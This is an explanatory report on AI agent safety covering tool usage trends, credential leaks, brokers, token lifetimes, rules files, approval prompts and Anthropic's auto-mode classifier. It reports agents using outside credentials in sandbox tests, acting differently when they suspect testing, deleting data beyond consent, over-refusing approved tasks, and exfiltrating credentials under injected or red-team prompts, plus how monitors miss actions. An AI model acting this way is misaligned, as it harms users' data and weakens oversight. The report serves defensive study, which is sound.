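*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 publicly available tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human reviewers agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

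Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These are harder to restrict than a tool that can only add calendar entries, because an agent that can click to open a page can also click to submit an order.

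Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. But Stein found that the number of packages with payment functions grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The 65% figure is based on package downloads, so it doesn't show what share of agents' activity is action. A download shows that someone installed a package, not that an agent used it, and Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The calculation also treats each installation as one use of every tool in the package. If a calendar package has one tool for reading entries and three for changing them, installing it adds three actions and one reading to the total, even if the agent only ever reads. Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the packages, and those figures stop in February 2026. The direction of the trend is more believable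 than the exact share.

### Newer models in a weakened sandbox

Controlled tests avoid the denominator problem, because the testers know how many times they ran the agent. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic placed it in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often it used credentials or files from outside. Help Net Security (November 2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported these results:

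| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The behavior closely resembles the PocketOS incident, where the agent picked up a token from a file unrelated to its task. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement, roughly a factor of 12.6. The two newer models differ by two scenarios in every thousand, which is too small to matter.

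Even at a rate of 3.1%, an agent would overstep about 11 times a year if it met one such situation every night and behaved as it did in the test, compared with about 142 times for Mythos 5. These situations may come up much less often in real jobs, because testers design the scenarios to provoke the behavior.

The models may also behave differently outside the test. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its score would overstate how careful it is in real use.

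The test also doesn't cover every kind of accident. The script that deleted 48,000 files on a Windows computer needed no outside credentials, so an agent could score 0% in the weakened sandbox and still make that mistake.

Other test results are more mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's pre-release tests, reports that it matched or beat its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test. But it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, though Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. These results concern attackers and people who misuse agents, so they provide little evidence about honest errors. They show that a newer model can improve in one respect while getting worse in another.

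### Fewer mistakes per task, more damage overall

A safer model can still be involved in more total harm, because the total depends on three quantities:

total harm = number of tasks × harmful incidents per task × average loss per incident

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks a month in a test system. One task in 100 goes wrong, at an average cost of $200, so the company loses $2,000 a month. It then switches to a model that goes wrong a tenth as often. Encouraged by the results, it gives the agent 20,000 tasks a month and lets it work on the live system, where the average accident costs $1,000. Now 20 tasks go wrong each month and the company loses $20,000. The average loss per task has halved, from $2 to $1, but the monthly loss is ten times larger.

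The number of tasks seems to be growing quickly. Stein found that monthly downloads of agent tool packages rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, a 175-fold increase. Downloads are not tasks, and the sandbox results cover a later period, so dividing one figure by the other would not give a reliable forecast of harm. But growth that large could easily outweigh a twelvefold improvement in behavior.

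Better models also encourage people to delegate more. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks whose results can be checked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a lower price than the previous version's and output up to 30% faster. During testing, the company's engineers used the new model for software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. One wrong command while moving a live system to new software can be very expensive, as DataTalks.Club discovered.

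An average rate also doesn't show the risk of many accidents happening at the same time. Stein points out that many agents run on the same few models, so a faulty update could cause the same error in all of them at once. A hosting company that can help one customer recover a deleted database might struggle to help a thousand at once.

A larger total loss doesn't by itself mean that companies should use agents less. In the example, the company gets 20 times as many tasks done for ten times the loss, which may be a good bargain, and people doing the same work would also have caused some accidents. The company also chose to widen the agent's access. If it had switched to the better model but kept the same number of tasks and the same permissions, its monthly loss would have fallen from $2,000 to $200.

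## How do an agent's credentials leak, and how can they be kept out of reach?

A credential leaks when it reaches a person or program that should not have it. Misuse is a separate problem, in which an agent uses a valid credential for something it wasn't created to do. At PocketOS, an agent deleted a database with a token created for managing web domains. This was misuse rather than a leak, because the token never left the company. If the agent had pasted the token into a public bug report, a stranger could have deleted the database.

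Leaks and misuse also need different repairs. After a leak, the owner can cancel the key and issue a new one, so the stranger's copy stops working. This doesn't prevent misuse, because the agent receives the new key and can do the same things with it. As OpenAI puts it, "a runtime credential is not task authority." The invoice agent could use its key to pay for a renewal that nobody had asked for.

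### Why agents make both problems worse

Most of the keys and tokens that developers use are bearer secrets, which work for anyone who holds them. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a proposal for safer agent logins, points out that coding agents usually inherit whatever bearer secrets are already on the developer's machine. Developers left such secrets in files long before there were agents, but an agent may read those files all day, along with bug reports and documentation written by strangers, any of which can contain instructions to the agent. The agent also starts other programs, which its own safeguards don't monitor.

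Agents also take in more than they need. When an agent prints a settings file to change one line, the harness adds the whole output to the prompt, including any password in the file. A developer making the same edit probably wouldn't remember the password.

An agent that comes across a key often can't tell what it is for, which makes misuse easier. Ganesan notes that if an agent acts with its user's own credentials, the service can't tell the agent from the user. The service's records may then show that the user deleted data when the agent did.

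### Where one password can end up

If a developer keeps a database password in a settings file so that an application can connect, any program running under the developer's account can read it. The machine probably holds other copies too. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a report from a security vendor that sells tools for finding exposed secrets, analysed data that malware called Shai-Hulud 2 had stolen from 6,943 machines. The data included 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build output and tool caches. The malware ran only on machines that had installed an infected package, and 59% of them were automated build servers, so these figures don't describe a typical laptop.

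If an agent investigating a failed connection prints a settings file that contains a password, the password enters the agent's context. If the model runs remotely, the provider receives the password with the next request. Anyone who can question the agent can then ask for the password, and anyone who can put text where the agent will read it can try to trick the agent into revealing the password.

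Credentials often leak by accident. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. They sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace, ran the 3,156 suspicious ones in isolated containers with fake credentials, and reviewed the results by hand. They found 520 skills that exposed credentials, of which 83 were malicious and 437 were careless. Of the 1,371 faults in the careless skills, 73.5% exposed information through output such as debugging messages.

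A developer typically adds a line that prints a login token to check that the login works, then forgets to remove it. In an ordinary program, the token appears on the developer's own screen, but when an agent runs the code, the token goes into the agent's context. One skill for working with Google's office software printed both the access token and the token used to renew access.

The study defines a leak broadly, since on a private machine the model provider may be the only outsider who sees the context. In addition, 237 of the careless skills behaved normally in ordinary use but exposed credentials when the testers planted hostile instructions. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal use. Forgotten print statements are a real problem whichever figure is right.

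A password in an agent's context can end up in logs, because companies record prompts and tool output to diagnose faults. LiteLLM (2026), whose gateway passes requests from applications to model providers, reported such a leak in March 2026. When a customer's own safety check returned the full request, LiteLLM logged the result, which could include API keys in plain text. Administrators with access to spending logs could read the keys, as could anyone with access to the system that stored the traces. LiteLLM listed the duration of the leak as unknown.

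Credentials can also leak through an agent's saved memory. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single key pasted into a chat can spread to the conversation history, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Many of these systems are designed to store information and retrieve it later. If the agent saves a note with the database password in it, a session weeks later can read the password, and so can a colleague's session if they share the memory.

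The agent may then write a test script that connects to the database, put the password in the script and commit it. Everyone with access to the repository can now read the password, and Git keeps it in the project's history even after someone deletes the line. If the repository is public, other people may copy the whole project, including the password. Chen and colleagues found that after owners removed credentials from their repositories, the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies.

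Sometimes the agent puts the password in a message, such as a support ticket explaining why the connection failed. Everyone who can open the ticket can then read the password, including any other agent that handles tickets. GitGuardian attributes 28% of the incidents it studied inside companies to places outside code repositories, such as the chat service Slack and the ticketing service Jira.

Finally, the agent can send the password to an outside service, whose operator can then read it. The service can be a familiar one. Ganesan describes a 2026 attack in which a specially written pull-request title hijacked several coding agents on build servers. The agents leaked the repositories' secrets through the code-hosting site, which they needed for their ordinary work.

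### How many secrets leak, and how soon strangers try them

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in its previous yearly count. But public commits rose by about 43%, so secrets per commit fell. The company also added 105 detectors during the year, which probably accounts for some of the increase in secrets found. About 1.28 million of the new secrets were for AI services, up 81%.

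GitGuardian also reported that 3.2% of commits listing Claude Code as a co-author exposed a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working without Claude Code. The yearly average and the August peak are slightly inconsistent, because an average of 3.2% can't be higher than a monthly peak of 3.1%. GitGuardian may have calculated them differently.

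For much of the year, these commits were also about twice as long as other commits. Claude Code may therefore have leaked secrets at roughly the human rate per line of code, though longer commits still mean more leaks per commit. GitGuardian cautions that developers decide what to publish and can override a tool's warnings. A co-author label doesn't show whether the agent or the developer added the secret. Still, the December figure is good evidence that agents need not be worse than people at keeping secrets out of commits.

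Credentials also leak through agents' own configuration files. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, of which 2,117 were valid. Popular setup guides often told users to put their keys directly in those files.

Strangers try exposed keys quickly. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), a company blog post, describes an experiment with 75 private repositories, each containing a working key for Amazon's cloud. The company made each repository public for a set time, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, and logged every use of its key. The earliest use came after about six minutes, and peternovakdev, who wrote the post, later said that most first uses came at around eight minutes.

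Responses were faster in tests by Cybenari, described in *Gone in 60 seconds* by the security vendor ThreatDown. The fastest took 127 seconds for keys on GitHub and under 60 seconds for keys on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Keys on an ordinary web server lasted 47 hours. Response time evidently depends heavily on where the keys are exposed, probably because automated scanners watch some sites continuously.

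The first person to try an exposed key may not be a thief. When a researcher writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center posted keys on GitHub some years ago, almost all the attempts to use them came from one company. But owners can't count on that, and many leave exposed keys working for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

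### Packages that steal keys

A secret can also leak without the agent handling it. Agents routinely install software packages to build or test code, and a package normally runs with the permissions of the user who installs it, so a malicious package can read the settings files.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes two malicious releases of the company's Python package on 24 March. The releases collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used to log in to other computers, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. They were available for about 40 minutes. Some people could have received one without asking for LiteLLM, because another package they used, such as an agent framework, installed it automatically. LiteLLM told anyone affected to treat every credential on the machine as compromised.

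Malware can use an agent to search for credentials. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. According to Ganesan, they did this partly by starting AI tools the victims had already installed and having them look for secrets. Malware can therefore misuse an agent even if its owner only uses it under close supervision.

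### Moltbook and platforms that hold many keys

Even if a user is careful, an agent's keys can leak from any service that stores them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular in January 2026. Its founder said AI had written all of the site's code. The security vendor Wiz describes in *Hacking Moltbook* how it found within minutes that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's entire database.

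Moltbook's pages contained a key for Supabase, the company that hosted the site's database. Supabase designs that kind of key to be public and relies on a separate set of rules to limit which records a visitor can see. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so the key gave access to everything in the database, including login tokens for 1.5 million agents belonging to about 17,000 people.

The API keys for 1.5 million agents that Fortune (2026) reported gave access to the agents' Moltbook accounts, not to their owners' email or bank accounts. However, the database also held private messages between agents, and some of these contained plain-text keys, in a valid format, for other services, including OpenAI. An owner whose agent had shared an OpenAI key in a private message could have to pay for a stranger's use of OpenAI's models.

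Visitors could also edit posts. Since agents read those posts, an intruder could have planted instructions in them and perhaps led the agents to reveal more secrets. Moltbook's first repair closed the main tables of keys and email addresses but left the posts open to editing. Wiz first contacted Moltbook late on 31 January, and Moltbook made the last repair about three hours later. It is unclear whether anyone had copied the keys by then.

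### When the user asks the agent to send the secret

In February 2026, Anthropic tested an attack that deceived the user rather than the agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how a researcher on an internal security team persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt the researcher had written. The prompt looked like ordinary work, but carrying it out meant sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

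Checking each action against what the user asked for could not have helped in this exercise, because the employee had submitted the instruction and the action matched it. Such a check can detect a mismatch when a web page tells the agent to send out a password, because the user didn't ask for that. To stop the action here, Anthropic needed limits that apply regardless of who is asking, such as keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing connection.

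Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same, though a contractor who recognised the credentials file might well have asked why anyone outside needed it. The 25 runs show that the model offered almost no protection once this employee had been fooled. Because they all used the same prompt, they don't show how often a different prompt would work or how often employees fall for such emails.

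After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack.

### Remove keys, then narrow the rest

The simplest remedy is to remove secrets the job doesn't need. If the employee's machine had held no cloud credentials, Claude would have had none to send. Someone setting up an agent to work overnight can give it a separate account or container with only the files for that job. They then also don't have to find all eight copies of each key.

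Most useful jobs need at least one key. If that key leaks, deleting the exposed copy doesn't disable it, so the owner must cancel it with the service that issued it. Scanners can find keys left in repositories, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, points out that agents can also leak secrets in output that nobody stores. Scanners that examine stored files can't find those leaks.

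The next step is to limit what each remaining key can do. In one 2025 incident that Ganesan describes, a malicious bug report in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token gave access to every repository the user could reach. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak.

GitHub offers tokens that users can limit in this way, but few seem to use them. The working credentials that GitGuardian found in the Shai-Hulud 2 data included 581 ordinary GitHub personal access tokens and 104 limited ones. Setting up a limited token takes more thought, and people often don't know in advance everything an agent will need.

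A narrow scope still permits every mistake inside it, and some services offer only broad permissions.

### A permanent token and a 15-minute token

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen key is useful. In a setup OpenAI describes, the system creates a token for each task, tied to the agent and the person who started the task. The agent's software then exchanges that token for short-lived credentials, each for a particular resource and action.

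Suppose a company has 20 projects and an agent is working on one of them overnight. It receives a token at 02:00 and accidentally publishes it in a commit at 02:02. A stranger first tries the token eight minutes later, as was typical in the Codatus test. The company's staff discover the leak and cancel the token at 09:00.

With a permanent token for the whole account, the stranger has access to all 20 projects for 6 hours and 50 minutes. A 15-minute token for a single project expires at 02:15, so the stranger has access to that project for five minutes. The table compares the two tokens in this and other cases.

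| What happens | Permanent, whole account | 15 minutes, one project |
|---|---|---|
| Published at 02:02, first tried at 02:10 | 20 projects exposed for nearly 7 hours | one project exposed for 5 minutes |
| Published at 02:10, first tried at 02:18 | 20 projects exposed for nearly 7 hours | already expired |
| Found in an old log a year later | still works unless someone has cancelled it | already expired |
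| Stolen by malware the moment it arrives | 20 projects exposed until someone cancels it | one project exposed for up to 15 minutes |
| Agent tries to delete data in another project | allowed | refused |
| Agent deletes the wrong data in its own project | allowed | allowed |

In the first leak, the short token gives a stranger five minutes, which is plenty of time to destroy the one project it covers. Its narrow scope protects the other 19 projects, while its short lifetime mainly stops the stranger from returning later. Multiplying projects by minutes makes the short token look safer than it is, because the leak exposes only five project-minutes with that token and 8,200 with the permanent one. A short lifetime also does little to limit an agent's own mistakes.

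Long jobs also need automatic token renewal, since a 25-hour run like the Codex experiment would use 100 tokens. If the secret used for renewal is stored beside the agent, a thief can take that instead and keep requesting new tokens. Malware that stays on the machine can also copy each new token as it arrives. Stopping the agent may not cancel a token it has already received.

Many tools don't support short-lived credentials. In a survey of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, cited by Ganesan, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth, the system used for many temporary logins.

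Removing long-lived credentials also doesn't stop an attacker who controls the system that is allowed to publish, because the attacker doesn't need to steal a key to use elsewhere. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* explains that after the attack in March, the company adopted a way of publishing its Python package without such credentials. On 21 October, its own release system built, signed and published another version that stole credentials.

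### A broker outside the sandbox

A credential broker lets an agent use a key without holding it. The broker is a separate program, outside the agent's sandbox, that stores the key and makes calls for the agent. To get a list of open bugs from GitHub, for example, the agent sends the broker a request that names the GitHub connection but contains no key. The broker adds the key, sends the request to GitHub and returns the list. If someone then tricks the agent into revealing everything it has, the attacker gets the list of bugs but not the key.

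Kenney and colleagues tested such a broker, made by their own company, Corvic AI. In September 2026 they ran 16 checks from inside the sandbox, and all had the expected security result. A request to GitHub succeeded, although they found no key in the sandbox's environment variables, the usual credential files or the request the agent's code had prepared. When they sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, the broker did not attach the key.

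That is encouraging, but the manufacturer's 16 checks can't rule out every leak. They did not cover an approved website redirecting the request elsewhere. The broker also failed to make one legitimate call because it put the key in the wrong part of the request, though this exposed nothing.

Anthropic uses a similar separation in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The virtual machine receives a session token with narrower permissions, and Anthropic can cancel that token without affecting the user's login. A thief could still copy the token, but it would give them much less access than the user's credentials would.

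Ganesan proposes keeping each key in secure hardware and tying every temporary token to it, so that a copied token would not work on another machine. A person would approve in advance which services and actions the agent could use. Ganesan has not yet built a full version, and the design would still allow misuse of the approved services and actions.

Hiding credentials from an agent doesn't stop it from making harmful requests. A broker that added the right token to every request would have let the agent delete the PocketOS database just as quickly. Kenney and colleagues rated the risks before and after adding their broker, on a scale up to 25. Their rating for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but their rating for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but the difference makes sense because hiding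 a key doesn't reduce what it can do.

A broker that also checks each request could allow calls that change web domains and refuse calls that delete storage, even if the hosting company doesn't offer a token that separates the two. Kenney and colleagues recommend using fixed rules outside the model to check the destination, the type of request and the amount of data. Someone has to write those rules for each service and update them when the service changes, which is probably why many people would rather paste in a token.

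A broker also gathers many keys in one place, which makes it a more valuable target. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored there and advised affected users to replace them. If a company runs one broker for all its agents, a break-in could expose every service they use.

Even a secure broker with sensible rules will carry out a mistaken action if the rules permit it. If the customer-service agent from the earlier example requests one of its mistaken $40 refunds, a broker that caps refunds at $50 will add the payment key and send the money.

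## Can a bad action be caught before it runs?

If the broker's rules permit a mistaken refund, something else has to catch it before it takes effect. The agent could hesitate, a person could refuse a permission prompt, or a second model could block the request. Current evidence suggests that the second model works best for plainly dangerous commands. All three do badly when the danger depends on something the user never mentioned, such as whose files the agent may delete.

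### Written rules

The easiest safeguard is to tell the agent what it may and may not do. Developers put these instructions in the request or in a rules file, a text file in the project folder that the harness adds to the prompt.

Telling an agent what the user has consented to does help. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents ordinary jobs that put something valuable at risk. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, and another is an old settings file with the only copy of a company's production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the settings file. In matched scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what the user had consented to, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed only that passage.

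A rule like this is still only text in the prompt. It makes some actions less likely, but no software checks the agent's next command against it. The PocketOS agent had a standing instruction not to run destructive commands, and breaking an explicit instruction was the most common failure in the GitHub reports that Al Hasan and Biswas collected.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a 278-word rules file with an enforced gate, a filter that blocks forbidden requests before they reach a service. Three agents worked on small projects that contained opportunities for forbidden actions, such as a powerful access token left in a file. In 90 steps behind the gate, the agents attempted five forbidden actions, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked them all.

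Five attempts are too few to show whether the file made a difference, and because of a scripting error Dhuri never tested the file without the gate at three of the four boundaries. The file may have influenced one agent. In all five runs without it, that agent used a token it had found in the project. With the file, that token never reached the service, though in one run only the gate stopped the agent from using a different token.

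Rules can also make agents perform worse. Dhuri's file included instructions to do exactly what the task specified and to add idempotency keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request and avoid errors such as charging a customer twice. The two instructions conflicted on these tasks. Codex added the keys, and its score on a set of hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents followed the task, and their scores barely changed. Both rules are sensible, but the person writing such a file can't easily predict which one an agent will prioritise.

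### Agents that stop when unsure

No list of rules covers every situation, so developers can also try to make the agent stop when it lacks something it needs. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call this informed abstention. The agent pauses before a tool call, names what is missing and takes a specific step to get it.

They describe three kinds of gap. The first is missing information. If a manager asks for a bonus for Sarah and the company employs two Sarahs, the agent should ask which one. The second is an unconfirmed fact, such as whether a server came back after a restart. The agent should make one limited check and hand over to a person if that fails. The third is missing authority, where the next step would commit money or change something important and nobody has specifically approved it. The agent should prepare the step, state what it will change and wait for approval. At PocketOS,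 the agent had not confirmed that the volume belonged to staging, and nobody had approved a deletion.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that developers currently reward agents for guessing over stopping to ask. On many benchmarks, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets full marks, while one that stops to ask for it may get none. Training also encourages guessing, because human raters tend to prefer confident, finished answers.

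Agents sometimes ask before they act. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports Anthropic's finding that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops for clarification more than twice as often as its user interrupts it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,208 versions of 69 operations tasks, varying how clearly the request identified its target and how much harm a mistake could do. Agents asked more often when the target was vaguer, but the potential harm made almost no difference. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect a shared or live system.

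The likely reason is that an unclear target gives the agent a specific question to ask ("which branch?"), while high stakes don't. When agents guessed at the vaguest targets, they got the job right without side effects 8.6% of the time, compared with 67.9% when the request named the target. The models in this study were small or are now dated, so current ones may well guess less.

The harness also has a large effect. One model asked a question in 31.8% of runs under one harness and 10.5% under another, perhaps because the first has a dedicated tool for asking the user. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the harness, and that the safest harness was one that asks before continuing.

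### The cost of stopping too often

An agent that refuses everything is perfectly safe and of no use. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian therefore tested seven models on 120 simulated tasks where the agent should stop and 24 where the user had already supplied everything, including approval. They tried each model with no policy on stopping, with a written policy in the prompt, and with checks enforced by software outside the model. Four of the seven show the range:

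| Model | Policy | Stopped when it should | Went ahead when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 53.3% | 79.2% |
| | written | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| | enforced | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 61.7% | 29.2% |
| | written | 75.8% | 8.3% |
| | enforced | 90.0% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 80.0% | 45.8% |
| | written | 81.7% | 62.5% |
| | enforced | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 50.8% | 91.7% |
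| | written | 63.3% | 83.3% |
| | enforced | 87.5% | 75.0% |

When a mild written policy asked GPT-4o to avoid guessing and make sure the user wanted to proceed, it carried out only one of the 24 tasks (4.2%) that its user had explicitly approved. The same policy made Gemini 2.5 Pro both safer and more useful, so a company has to test a cautious prompt on its own agent to know its effect.

The enforced version looks best for every model shown except Llama, which went ahead with fewer approved jobs. It checked that required fields were present and that the last action had worked, and it used a separate model to check whether the user had given approval. But the agents in that condition also had an extra sentence in their prompt telling them not to ask again once the user had said yes. That sentence alone might explain much of GPT-4o's recovery from 4.2% to 91.7%. The gain in safety is easier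 to credit to the checks.

Needless stops cause longer delays when nobody is there to answer. If an agent asks a question at 01:00 and its user reads it at 08:00, the job is delayed by seven hours. The agent can still finish everything else overnight if the doubtful step comes last, such as deleting the old copy after a migration. But if the first step is the doubtful one, the whole night is wasted, and a user who loses several nights this way will probably try to turn the questions off.

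### What people approve

A permission prompt passes the decision to a person, who may know things the agent doesn't. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are safe, and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

When Claude presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. They may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, so the 39% doesn't measure how much danger they catch. It does show that the same people read and push back when they get one substantial question instead of many small ones. Becoming less attentive after approving many prompts is known as approval fatigue.

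Users start 25% of interactive sessions with approval prompts bypassed. By June, nearly half of active command-line users had also written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A session listed as manually approved may therefore include many commands that nobody looked at.

### One dangerous prompt among the routine ones

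To measure how well people catch a bad command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a second model checks each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode alone blocked 800 commands and the person alone blocked six. By subtraction, both blocked 137 (937 − 800) and neither blocked 110 (1,053 − 937 − 6).

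| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding a human check to the classifier would have caught six of its 116 misses, raising the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Based on their overall record, the testers would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Commands that got past the classifier apparently tended to look harmless to people too.

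Fatigue explains part of the result. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so showing people fewer prompts would have a limited effect.

Developers probably do better than 13.6% on their own projects, but the study didn't measure how much better. The testers had no project at stake and knew little about the codebase, whereas a developer at PocketOS would have had a strong reason to refuse the deletion of a live database. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and the commands in the study were clearly dangerous, while the request that destroyed PocketOS's data identified its target only by an ID that even the founder might not have recognised.

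The company that sells the classifier also paid for the comparison. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted that people stop reading prompts and that auto mode is the better option. He also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

### How the classifier works

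During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A user who was asleep could not have prevented this kind of accident. But Anthropic chose the example to promote the feature, and one success isn't enough to estimate how often auto mode catches such commands.

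Auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its design. Actions that only read data run without a check, and so do edits to files inside the project, since developers can normally undo those with version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and the output because it might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

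The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a single yes or no on each action and is instructed to err towards blocking. In the second, it reasons through only the flagged actions. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage flagged 8.5%. The second cleared most of these, leaving 0.4%, or about 40 calls, wrongly blocked. It also cleared some dangerous actions, so the share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both.

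When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the mode it is running in has no user to ask, the process ends. An overnight job may stop before it finishes, which is annoying but much better than letting the agent keep trying.

However, a blocked command may be harmless. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include at least one block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if Gusto's staff see the same 0.4% rate of false blocks, a session with 25 harmless commands has roughly a 10% chance of containing one, so false alarms could account for the entire Gusto figure.

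### Why the miss rate runs from 7% to 81%

Published miss rates for auto mode differ by more than a factor of ten:

| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after hardening | not stated | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous operations tasks, April 2026 | 142 | 81% |

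The versions of auto mode differ somewhat, but the choice of actions matters far more. The 17% figure best represents ordinary accidents, because its 52 actions are ones Claude attempted while trying to help Anthropic's employees. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out subtler ones that nobody noticed, and the classifier would probably have missed a larger share of those.

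In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), the agent tries a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, and the classifier treats the request as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks outweighed the benefits in every version it tried.

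The 11% is lower because the testers' commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous. The 7% comes from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes the attacks Anthropic had already seen, but the improvement also held on a separate set that Apollo kept back. There, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

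The miss rate is lowest for deliberate attacks because stealing data is usually easy to tell apart from what the user asked for, while an overeager cleanup looks much like the cleanup the user wanted. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in normal use.

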